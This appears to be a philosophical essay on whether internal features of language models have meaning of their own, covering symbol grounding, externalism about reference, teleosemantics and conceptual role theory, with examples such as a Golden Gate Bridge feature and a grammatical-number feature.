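The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Harnad's question differed from Searle's. Searle asked whether a computer could understand what it processes, and his argument applies to every computer. Harnad asked what it takes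 for a symbol system to enter a meaningful state, and he thought the problem arose only for systems that work on symbols. He proposed connecting the basic symbols to their objects through the senses. A robot with cameras and hands might therefore satisfy Harnad, but Searle would say that the cameras only give the computer more symbols to process.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. When the other speaker describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise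 that followed similar messages before. She finds the reply meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, facing a bear, she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning by training on the form of language alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Their argument is about training data, so unlike Searle's, it leaves open the possibility that a computer trained on other data could learn meanings. The bear example illustrates a separate claim about what a system trained only on form will be unable to do. Chatbots now routinely answer requests like the one about the sticks, so this prediction has held up no better than Bruner's about metaphor. The catapult example is more useful to the derived view because the octopus's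 success in it doesn't settle who supplied the meaning.

### Codes that need a reader, and parts that are not persons

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" a stimulus. In *Neural coding* (2019), Brette replies to critics of his earlier argument against this usage. He accepts "encodes" as a description of a correlation that an experimenter has observed. He objects that neuroscientists then write of the brain "decoding" or "reading" the code, although nobody has shown that it does. Decoding a signal means recovering the original message from it. An experimenter who chose the stimulus can do that, but the brain never had access to the stimulus as the experimenter describes it.

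Brette asks whom the information is for. He discusses the cells that drive the heartbeat, which fire at a rate that varies with running speed. Two of his critics agreed that it would be wrong to say these cells encode running speed, but he finds that their definition of a code doesn't explain why. He also agrees with Mirski and Bickhard that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows what stands for what. If the interpreter is another part of the brain that works by encodings, it needs an interpreter too, and so on without end.

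This applies easily to features. A researcher who knows that a feature fires on flattery can use it to detect flattery, but the model's later layers receive only numbers, without her labels, and compute other numbers from them. Yet Brette doesn't conclude that people supply all meaning. He thinks organisms build up knowledge of their surroundings from their own perspective, and that we should look for representation in such processes instead of in codes. His argument therefore supports the derived view of features only if a language model has no perspective comparable to an organism's, a question he doesn't discuss here.

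In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of attributing to a part what only makes sense when said of the whole. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine* (2024) gives the examples of crediting a car's speed to its engine and calling a brain, rather than a person, wise. On this view, a feature can't recognise deception any more than a neuron can, even if the model as a whole understood everything it wrote.

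Bennett and Hacker have a good case against saying that features recognise, believe or want things, but a weaker one against saying that a feature is about something, because parts often are. A cross on a map stands for a church, although it believes nothing and is only part of the map. A defender of the derived view will point out that the cross stands for a church because people use maps, so the example can't show that a part has content without anyone to interpret it. But the objection to features is then that only researchers interpret them, and it no longer matters that they are parts.

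### How speakers settle what words mean

Besides denying that features have content of their own, the view holds that people produce meaning together by using signs with one another and adjusting when they misunderstand. This part is closer to what Bruner cared about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the constraints on this process. Sounds and marks could mean anything, and conventions narrow the possibilities. In Britain "boot" can refer to the luggage space of a car, and in Canada to footwear. A speaker chooses between such conventions by what she intends, but she can only mean something that her listeners could work out. If she tells Canadians in Toronto that there is something in the boot, she has no reason to expect them to think of a car, so she can't use the sentence to say that something is in the car's luggage space.

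Researchers settle the labels of features in a similar way. One group proposes the label "Golden Gate Bridge", critics produce passages that don't fit, and the group can defend the label, narrow it or give it up. The participants are people, apart from the occasional labelling model. They use the feature as evidence, as palaeontologists use a fossil when they argue about what to call it, but the feature can't correct them if they misunderstand it.

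Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers also supply the meaning of a model's sentences. If an ant crawling in the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by will read it as if a competent speaker had written it. She may picture an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but if pressed she will agree that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she supplies "ersatz" and hold that chatbots' answers have only this kind of meaning. Ersatz meaning can still be useful. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat can will take "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading answers the question, and she will learn something true.

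### Features that nobody coded in advance

One reply to the derived view starts from how features come about. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a short program that tests whether a number is prime. Given 5009, it tries to divide by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor and prints that 5009 is prime. The printed line has that meaning because a programmer wrote steps that test whether a number is prime. Bruner had this kind of machine in mind, and its derived content is easy to explain.

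A trained network has no such programmer. Kelly adds in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that one cannot work out a language model's internal organisation from its training objective alone. Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with older programs that turn data into text, such as those that write weather forecasts from simulation results. A forecasting program's engineers decide what information it will express and in which words. When a chatbot writes "those pieces" to refer to a user's essays, no designer has decided that it should refer to them or how.

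Training also produces distinctions that no one put into the model. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". At first, the numbers for its occurrences in the training text differ only at random. Training then pushes some of them in one direction, which helps the model predict nearby words such as "tennis" and "serve", and others in another direction, which helps with "din" and "banging". The model ends up with two groups of activations that correspond to two English words. A token such as "bat" starts with the same numbers in every context, but later layers adapt them to the context, as Grindrod points out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore wrong to claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment.

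All this confirms that "preassigned" is the wrong word for features, but it doesn't refute the four premises, which concern labels that people add after training. A defender of the derived view can accept that training sorts the occurrences of "racket" into two groups, but it doesn't follow that either group is about noise. The neighbours with the oddly named pets could also have two words spelled "racket", and a model trained on their text would separate them equally well.

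The absence of a designer may strengthen the derived view. The makers of the fuel gauge and the prime-number program decided what their outputs were about, but nobody did this for a feature. If content has to come from someone's intentions, a feature that researchers haven't yet labelled has none, unlike the gauge's reading. Researchers labelled feature 31,164,353 only after training had finished, and the label changed nothing in the model. A defender of the derived view will infer that meaning plays no part in what the model does. An opponent can argue from the same fact that labels don't matter, because whatever made the feature useful to the model was there before anyone looked at it. To choose between them, we would need to know whether training can give a state a function, and whether having a function gives it content.

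### Whether words keep their reference in a model's output

Externalists in the philosophy of language give a different argument against premise 4. They hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it, so the one thing Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano because it comes from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

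A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read receives the same word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that a model has only the forms of words, which don't determine what the words refer to. The forms in the training text have a long history of use that can connect them to the world, whether or not the model has access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They think it depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using the words.

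Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the named thing and add to the shared information about it. Consumers get the name and the information from others, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle. On Grindrod's account, language models are consumers of every name they use, whereas every human speaker is a producer for some names. This preserves part of the sceptics' point, because the models depend on people to maintain the connection between words and things.

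Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Saul Kripke, himself a founder of externalism, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't have this intention, even an unspoken one, because training gives them only correlations between tokens.

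But people's words often keep their meaning when the intention is missing. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse gives a patient a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although he intended none. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and loses the point. Stone and Stojnić regard the aardvark's name as a new word that happens to have the same spelling. In their view, a string is meaningful if it belongs to a conventional language, has the right causal history and fits into a coherent conversation, and chatbots' sentences normally meet all three conditions.

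In the case of English\*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that a model would have the same weights if the community's words had other meanings, and they conclude that its outputs don't preserve meaning. Externalists have long drawn a different conclusion from cases of this form. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has another chemical composition. Its inhabitants don't yet know any chemistry, and they have the same beliefs about their liquid as people on Earth have about water. Still, "water" refers to different substances on the two planets. Nobody infers from this that the word is meaningless. The case shows that speakers' beliefs don't fix the reference of their words, and a model's weights may not fix the reference of its words either.

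If two models with identical weights had each learned from a different planet's texts, an externalist would expect "water" to refer to different things in the two models, as it does for speakers on the two planets.

The externalists have the better case about output words, but a shared vocabulary isn't enough without an argument about what gives the words their meaning. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever warn that English syntax doesn't guarantee English content, since a system could in principle use our words to express contents of its own.

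### From output words to internal units

The derived view of features could still be right despite this argument, because output words and features have different histories. Writers have passed the name "Peano" to one another for more than a century, and a model that prints it continues that chain of use. No community has ever used feature 31,164,353 to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, no speaker learned it from another, and its number is an arbitrary result of one training run. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about words, and their argument doesn't extend to directions in the activations.

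Grindrod holds that a model's sentences are meaningful because they belong to a language people already use, but that a model trained only to predict text doesn't plausibly meet the conditions for having internal states with content. Such a model could learn equally well to predict an artificial language whose expressions had never referred to anything.

Stone and Stojnić come closer to connecting words with internal units. They think that the word a speaker produces depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary was selected, and that something similar happens in a model. If the activations for "racket" in the sense of noise lead to the output, the model has produced that word and not the name of the sports equipment. Those activations also formed in response to people's uses of the word, so one might say that they inherit its reference.

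An internal state can help to select a word without being about what the word refers to. It might be about the word itself, or about nothing. Many features also don't correspond to a single word. The bridge feature responds to photographs and to names in several languages, and a feature for errors in code responds to many kinds of mistakes. The bridge's different names all refer to the same object, though, which suggests that the feature might get its content directly from the bridge rather than from any one word.

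Cappelen and Dever offer a principle that could work this way. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. The bridge is presumably the main cause of the texts and pictures that activate the feature most strongly. The answer is less clear if we also count the weak activations, most of which critics say have nothing to do with the bridge. Someone has to decide which activations count, and the derived view allows researchers to do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that causes are everywhere and that not every effect represents its cause.

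Cappelen and Dever don't expect to find content by inspecting a network's parts. In their example, a bank's neural network gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that number shows about her. The bank replies that it shows nothing by itself and that only the whole network assesses her. Cappelen and Dever don't simply accept this answer, but they think that researchers who search the computations for content are looking in the wrong place. They compare these researchers to someone who studies the threads of a dollar bill to learn why it is valuable, when its value comes from what people do with it.

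A defender of the derived view could accept this comparison, since it places the source of meaning among people. But Cappelen and Dever think the external facts that matter include history as well as present use. They suggest that some of our visual experiences represent faces partly because our ancestors depended on recognising one another, and evolution selected for the ability. No one had to interpret those experiences for them to be about faces. This explanation doesn't depend on a shared language, so it could apply to states that never appear as words. If training gives features content in the way evolution gave it to those experiences, premise 4 is false, and features had content before anyone labelled them.

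## The view that a feature gets its content from how the model uses it

Cappelen and Dever's explanation of how visual experiences come to be about faces belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function that selection, learning or training gave it. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. Nobody had to assign it that function, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective whatever anyone thinks. If an internal state can similarly acquire the function of indicating something, it can also fail to indicate it, and that failure is an error even if nobody interprets the state. Premise 4 of the derived view would then be false for any feature with the right kind of training history.

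### From carrying information to having a function

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. In his sense, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that misrepresentation would then be impossible if representing something were the same as carrying information about it. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine, for example, carries no information about a fire, so it can't carry false information about one.

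Dretske's solution was to add a period of learning. Suppose that some state in a young bird's brain occurs whenever the bird sees a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous. At first the state has no effect on what the bird eats. After a few monarchs have made the bird sick, learning connects this state, rather than another, to turning away, because this one indicates monarchs. On Dretske's account, the state has then acquired the function of indicating them. When the bird later turns away from a harmless butterfly with similar wings, the state carries no information that a monarch is present, but it still has the function of indicating one. It has failed at that function, so it has misrepresented the butterfly.

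Ruth Millikan gave more importance to the part of the system that uses the signal. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Suppose nine slaps in ten are false alarms. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was a predator, and this is why they still dive at the sound. On this account, the slap means danger, even though there usually isn't any, so a state's content need not be what it correlates with best.

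Karen Neander returned the emphasis to the mechanism that produces the signal and what that mechanism has the function of responding to. Her approach and Millikan's differ on whether a frog's brain state is about food or about small dark moving things. Millikan's favours food, because only food has nourished the frog, while Neander's favours small dark moving things, because the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. A feature labelled "deception" raises the same problem, since earlier layers might compute it from certain turns of phrase while later layers use it to predict how a liar will continue.

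Most of these theories started from biological evolution, which language models don't undergo. Nicholas Shea's version is the easiest to apply to language models. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea also allows functions to come from learning or design, provided that a process stabilises successful behaviour and that internal states reliably help to guide that behaviour. Training a neural network fits this description fairly well. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure computes whether raising or lowering each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) would have reduced the error, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. Connections that help to reduce the error grow, and nothing in the procedure works to maintain the others.

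### How a function makes some firings mistakes

The imaginary dog feature from the discussion of mutual information fires on 45 of 50 passages about dogs and on 5 of 50 others. If its firing causes later layers to raise the probability of words such as "leash", and training kept those connections because they improved predictions on passages about dogs, then firing has the function of indicating dogs. The five false alarms and the five missed dog passages are therefore errors.

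The reversed feature, which fires on 5 dog passages and 45 others, carries exactly as much information. If it fed into the same later layers, it would be wrong ninety times in a hundred. But training would change the sign of the connections so that firing lowered the probability of "leash", and firing would come to have the function of indicating that a passage is not about dogs. The reversed feature would then also be wrong only ten times in a hundred. What counts as an error depends on what the later layers do with the feature and why training made them do it.

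A state's function can be as vague as the history that produced it. If every monarch in the bird's youth had orange and black wings, and nothing else did, learning did not determine whether the state was about monarchs or about wings of that pattern. This is the disjunction problem again, with past correlations in place of present ones. Teleosemantics can narrow the possible contents when the history includes cases in which only one of them explains the success.

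### Harding's three tests and the number of a subject

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned ideas from this literature into criteria for language models. These criteria closely match Millière and Buckner's three conditions: information about a property, use of that information in the model's task, and the possibility of misrepresenting the property.

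Grammatical number makes a good test case. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A toy model might have a feature that is +2 at a plural noun and −2 at a singular one. To choose the verb, it adds up the two nouns' values, giving most of the weight to the subject:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6.

The result is positive, so the model writes "are".

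Researchers test for information by training a probe to predict from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes this as a way to estimate mutual information, and notes that the score also depends on the classifier and dataset. The toy feature passes this test easily. But most English plurals end in "s", so the probe might be detecting spelling. Researchers can check this with "children", which is plural without an "s", and "news", which ends in "s" but takes a singular verb.

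To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it and see whether the verb changes. If they set the value at "keys" to −2, the sum becomes −2 and the model should write "is". Harding argues that the choice of intervention matters. According to Williams and colleagues, she criticises iterative null space projection because it can't separate the property researchers have in mind from others that occur with it. This technique repeatedly finds the directions from which a linear probe can read a property and deletes them. If researchers deleted number this way, they might delete the final "s" too, and if agreement then got worse, they couldn't tell which of the two the model had relied on.

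Real models pass close versions of both tests. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, relies on a linear encoding of number to give verbs the correct form. BERT encodes number differently for nouns and for verbs, and the study identified the layers in which the information passes from nouns to verbs. The toy model's single feature is therefore a simplification, because BERT apparently has two encodings with the same content, and the later one depends on the earlier.

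The test for misrepresentation needs a case in which the feature gets the number wrong. Suppose that in a long sentence the toy model gives too much weight to the nearer noun:

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.8.

The model now writes "The keys to the cabinet is". The natural conclusion is that the state at the verb misrepresented the subject as singular. But the state could also be described as accurately carrying the number of whichever nouns the model weighted most, with the error only in the weighting. No measurement on this sentence can show which description is right. The training history supports the first, because training strengthened the path from noun to verb for the sake of predicting verbs, and English verbs agree with their subjects. The third test therefore requires a claim about function as well as an experiment.

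Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts nearly the same information condition and conditions similar to the use condition, but drops the misrepresentation condition. Harding included it because, like Shea, she wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. In the toy model, the value −0.8 leads to "is" only because of how the later layers respond to it, and a correct value could also lead to the wrong verb if something went wrong in those layers. This gives researchers who want to explain behaviour a good reason not to test for misrepresentation separately. It helps less in deciding whether a feature has content or only carries information, since the possibility of error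 separates the two.

Even a feature that passes all three tests may be about nothing beyond the text. The word "scissors" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one object, so a number feature should be positive there. The feature is about the word's grammar rather than the number of objects. The bridge feature is more interesting because its label names a physical object, a bridge in San Francisco.

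### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything if they lead only to more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same about language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers). The positions of these vectors reflect how people use words, whereas the symbols in older programs were arbitrary. But a model that goes only from vectors to other vectors still seems to be on a "carousel of numbers", with no more connection to the world than Harnad's symbols.

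Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people may mean when they say that a model needs grounding. A representation of dogs has referential grounding if it connects to actual dogs. It has sensorimotor grounding if it connects to other representations of how dogs look and sound, and relational grounding if it connects to representations such as "pet" and "furry". Two speakers achieve communicative grounding when they make sure they mean the same thing by "dog". Epistemic grounding links a word to a store of facts, as in MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections by consulting a set of medical rules.

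Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds connect it to other representations, whose meaning also needs explaining. An image of a dog inside a system must already be about dogs before it can help make the word "dog" about them, and the same is true of a database entry. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the problem, but thinks it remains unsolved.

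Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate reference from the senses. In it, scientists fit millions of people at birth with an implant that records everything they see, hear and do, then train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. This network would link words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But it learns from recordings of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model learns from their writing. The recordings contain more information about the world than text does, but they differ from it only in degree. If a language model's relation to dogs lacks something, adding senses doesn't automatically supply it, contrary to what Harnad's proposal of cameras might suggest.

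### What training has to do

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states two conditions for reference. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying information about it.

It is fairly easy to argue that a model's states meet the information condition. People write about things they have dealt with, so their text carries information about those things. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". The model is connected to these things through other people, but most of what anyone knows about enriched uranium also comes from other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this dependence on people explains how a model's states come to have content, but doesn't make that content depend on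 anyone's interpretation.

The selection condition is harder to meet. During its main training, a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and it succeeds when its prediction matches the text. To secure reference, training must also give the model a function whose success depends on the world outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use after the main training to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. People rank several answers to the same question for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If raters who know that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 prefer answers with that date, training strengthens whatever in the model produced it. Success then depends on when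 the bridge opened, so a model that later answers 1927 fails at something it was trained to do.

A model meets this condition if its successes during training depended on the facts. It doesn't have to be accurate, just as beavers don't have to be right about predators.

On this account, a system's internal states refer to the world only if its training rewards it for getting the world right, whether or not it has eyes or a body. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, fails this test because its training includes no such reward. SayCan, a robot with a language model that breaks instructions into steps, probably fails too, since the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière think there is little doubt that an agent Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room passes. It looked at unfamiliar objects, received sentences such as "This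 is a dax", and earned rewards for picking up the right one. The bridge feature's response to photographs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it refers to the bridge.

### Tracking the world or tracking text

The main training supplies far more text than the later stages, and it is where most features presumably form. Whether it selects for tracking the world is unclear, because the best prediction is sometimes false. Suppose that 70% of the texts that raise the subject repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and 30% deny it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 has an average error, in bits, of

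−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88.

A model that gives the myth only 0.1 and the truth 0.9 does much worse:

−0.7 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 2.37.

Training would push the second model towards the first, even though the second is right about brains.

But these figures concern the output, and a model might predict best if some internal state tracked the truth. A neurology textbook and a self-help website treat the myth differently. A model with one state for what is true and another for how careful the writer is could predict both, and it could do so for thousands of myths without learning separately how the two kinds of source treat each one. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which people's practice of referring to things has left relational traces in language and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.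 Whether training has done this for a particular feature is an empirical question.

Board games provide the clearest example of prediction selecting for more than text. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the game Othello, and it developed internal states that track the position on the board. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that prediction alone can secure reference in domains like this. Tracking the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves, so the states acquired that function. However, the example is weaker than it looks, because training could not have favoured tracking the board over tracking the text. The position in Othello follows entirely from the moves so far, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the text, and the two always agree in a legal game. Tracking the bridge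 can differ from tracking a text about it, because the text can be wrong.

The later training has its own weakness, because its reward depends on what human raters accept. If they all believed the myth about brains, training would strengthen it. But learning often relies on a proxy like this. The young bird learned from nausea, which tracked poison well enough for the bird's brain state to be about poisonous butterflies. Raters' approval can track truth in the same way when they know or check the facts. When they can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, their rankings select only for plausibility, and there are no grounds for saying that the states training strengthens are about anything more.

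In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak raises a related worry about simple controllers, such as the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller until it works and people judge its success, just as they do with a chatbot, so he asks how the two differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states have a little content too, since they don't claim that content brings understanding or a mind. Or they could say that engineers deliberately gave the controller its function, whereas nobody chose what a model's internal states would do. The second answer fits better with their aim of avoiding derived content, but it relies heavily on the engineers' ignorance of what those states would do.

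A harder problem for interpretability is that a function of the whole model doesn't automatically pass to its parts. Feedback from raters may give a chatbot the function of answering truthfully, but few of the raters' questions will have concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature may have survived this stage because nothing disturbed it. The feature itself refers to the bridge only if carrying information about the bridge helped the model succeed. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to look at the training, because surveying the finished model's behaviour won't show it.

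Even if the feature has such a function, and therefore has content, researchers' label for that content could be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in the post that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly alien, because training favors distinctions that matter for prediction or reward, and these needn't match human concepts. The feature's function might be to track something English has no word for, which includes the bridge, its fame and the way tourists write about it.

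### A duplicate model without a history

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. They could, on a theory that ties content to history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a perfect duplicate of a person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but his brain states have no history of selection or learning, so classical teleosemantics implies that they are not about anything.

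To adapt the case to a chatbot, suppose that a faulty machine fills a disk with random numbers that happen to match a trained chatbot's weights. This duplicate answers every question as the chatbot does, and it contains a unit that behaves exactly like the bridge feature. But it has no training history, whereas an ordinary copy can share the original's history because its weights result from the original's training.

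According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first. Once he began to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback, patterns of success and failure would stabilise and his states would acquire content. This answer is sensible for a creature that keeps learning, but it works less well for the duplicate chatbot, whose weights stay fixed while people use it. Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning from examples in a prompt as genuine learning, but its effects end with the conversation. Apart from that, the duplicate could acquire content only through more training, or perhaps through people keeping it running because its answers were useful.

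Some readers take this as a refutation, because they think two systems that behave identically for identical internal reasons can't differ in whether their states mean anything. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that many properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, and a burn that looks exactly like sunburn is not sunburn if a lamp caused it. These examples show that the position is coherent, but not that content depends on history too. One could also drop the history and appeal only to what a state does now. But the theory used history to determine which of the dog feature's firings were mistakes, so a theory based on present use would need another way to do this.

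Actual chatbots do have training histories, so the case gives no reason to deny that their states have content. But probes and interventions would give the same results on the trained model and on the duplicate, and researchers would assign the same labels to both. If teleosemantics is true, those results can identify which states are candidates for content, but only facts about training can show that they have it.

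### Whether the account assumes what it should explain

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (March 2026), Wu raises a different objection, to using teleosemantics to explain how a system first comes to have meaningful states. Wu grants that natural selection presupposes no content, and that teleosemantics may correctly explain why a state means one thing rather than another. But selection has shaped many things that represent nothing, so teleosemantics also requires that other parts of the system use the state to guide behaviour. Wu argues that a system organised to use states in this way has already made the transition the theory was supposed to explain. Dretske's learning period has the same flaw, since learning can recruit an indicator only in a system already equipped to use indicators. Explaining that equipment in the same way would require some earlier organisation,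 which would itself need explaining, and so on.

Wu uses a comparison to genetics to answer the objection that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Early geneticists left the gene unexplained, but they wanted to explain inheritance and could leave the gene's chemistry to another science. An explanation of content that stops at a system that already uses content is more like explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication, because it assumes what it is supposed to explain.

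The number feature suggests a better reply. Before training, a model's weights are random. By chance, the activations at singular and plural nouns differ slightly along some direction, and the weights that choose the verb respond slightly to that difference. When the response happens to favour the right verb, training strengthens both the difference and the response. After many such steps, the later layers depend on the feature. We can describe this process in terms of numbers, errors and adjustments, without assuming that the later layers treat the feature as being about nouns. If "use" means an influence that training preserved because it reduced error, teleosemantics does not presuppose content.

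Wu would probably say that this process yields only a "statistical encoding", a state tuned to regularities in the data. For Wu, a physical description of how the state arose doesn't yet explain why it counts as a representation. A representation, in Wu's sense, is directed at something, later operations are sensitive to what it is about, and the system is organised so that it, and not just an outside observer, can recognise when the representation fails. Wu cites evaluations in which language models did well when word statistics favoured the right answer and badly when they didn't, but doesn't present this as proof that the models lack representations. The evaluations date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

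Wu's objection depends largely on the requirement that a system recognise its own failures. Wu argues that this requirement isn't too strict, because the major theories already aim to explain states of this kind. But teleosemantics as Dretske and Millikan developed it doesn't include the requirement. The bird's brain state misrepresents the harmless butterfly even if nothing in the bird registers the mistake, and a number feature that leads to "The keys to the cabinet is" can be wrong in the same modest way. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who uses teleosemantics to credit models with rich, self-correcting representation, but weak against the claim that some features have a minimal content that can be mistaken. A critic can still accept the whole account of training and deny that it amounts to aboutness, but she would have to say what the bird has in addition, since it learned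 in much the same way.

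## The view that content comes from the relations among features

The duplicate chatbot whose weights matched a trained chatbot's by chance had no training history, so teleosemantics implies that its states are about nothing. But its features are related to one another exactly as the original's are. If those relations give features their content, the duplicate's states have the same content as the original's, and researchers could learn what a feature is about by examining the finished model. The relations might be inferences that link one concept to others, or distances between features that together form a kind of map.

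### Concepts defined by their connections

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) answers Bender and Koller's octopus argument by denying that meaning depends on reference. "Aphid-sized accordion" has a meaning although no such accordion exists. People who understand "postage stamp" can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or scents that intelligent ants use as stamps, and they can't have had all these in mind when they learned the phrase. Each counts as a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" therefore depends on its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

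Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. To apply it to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers would ask which other features activate it and which ones it strengthens or suppresses. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't determine what a model's internal states mean from its architecture, training data and objective, because these may not show how the states relate to each other. They think a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts produced the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces.

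The relations must include more than which features are active together. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts, so a plain sum of features can't distinguish them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) approximated activations by binding each word to its grammatical role before adding the results. For sentences of this form, the approximation captured more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models.

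Conceptual role theory has trouble explaining error. If a name's role consisted only of what its user believes, then Luke, the student in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, would mean Gödel by "Peano", and his mistaken sentence would be true. Similarly, a model that links "bat" to laying eggs may have a false belief about bats or a true one about some other concept. To call the link a mistake, we need to know which links fix the meaning and which only reflect beliefs, and a list of the links doesn't include that information.

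Piantadosi and Hill hold a less extreme version of the theory, in which reference is an optional aspect of a concept's role and matters for only some concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents two separate replies to the sceptics, one based on roles and the other on a community's history of using a word, but one could combine them. The history would determine whom "Peano" refers to, and the role would supply the rest of its meaning. Relations inside the model would then be only one source of content.

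According to Piantadosi and Hill, a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with symbols for TRUE and FALSE. Suppose a unit in a network outputs +1 when both its inputs are +1, and −1 otherwise. If +1 stands for TRUE, the unit computes AND. But if +1 stands for FALSE, the unit outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so it computes OR. Its relations to its inputs are the same on both readings. Adding a unit that turns +1 into −1 and −1 into +1 doesn't settle which reading is right, because that unit computes NOT on both. We would have to look at what the larger system does with +1, for instance whether it asserts the sentences assigned +1.

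### A map of three towns

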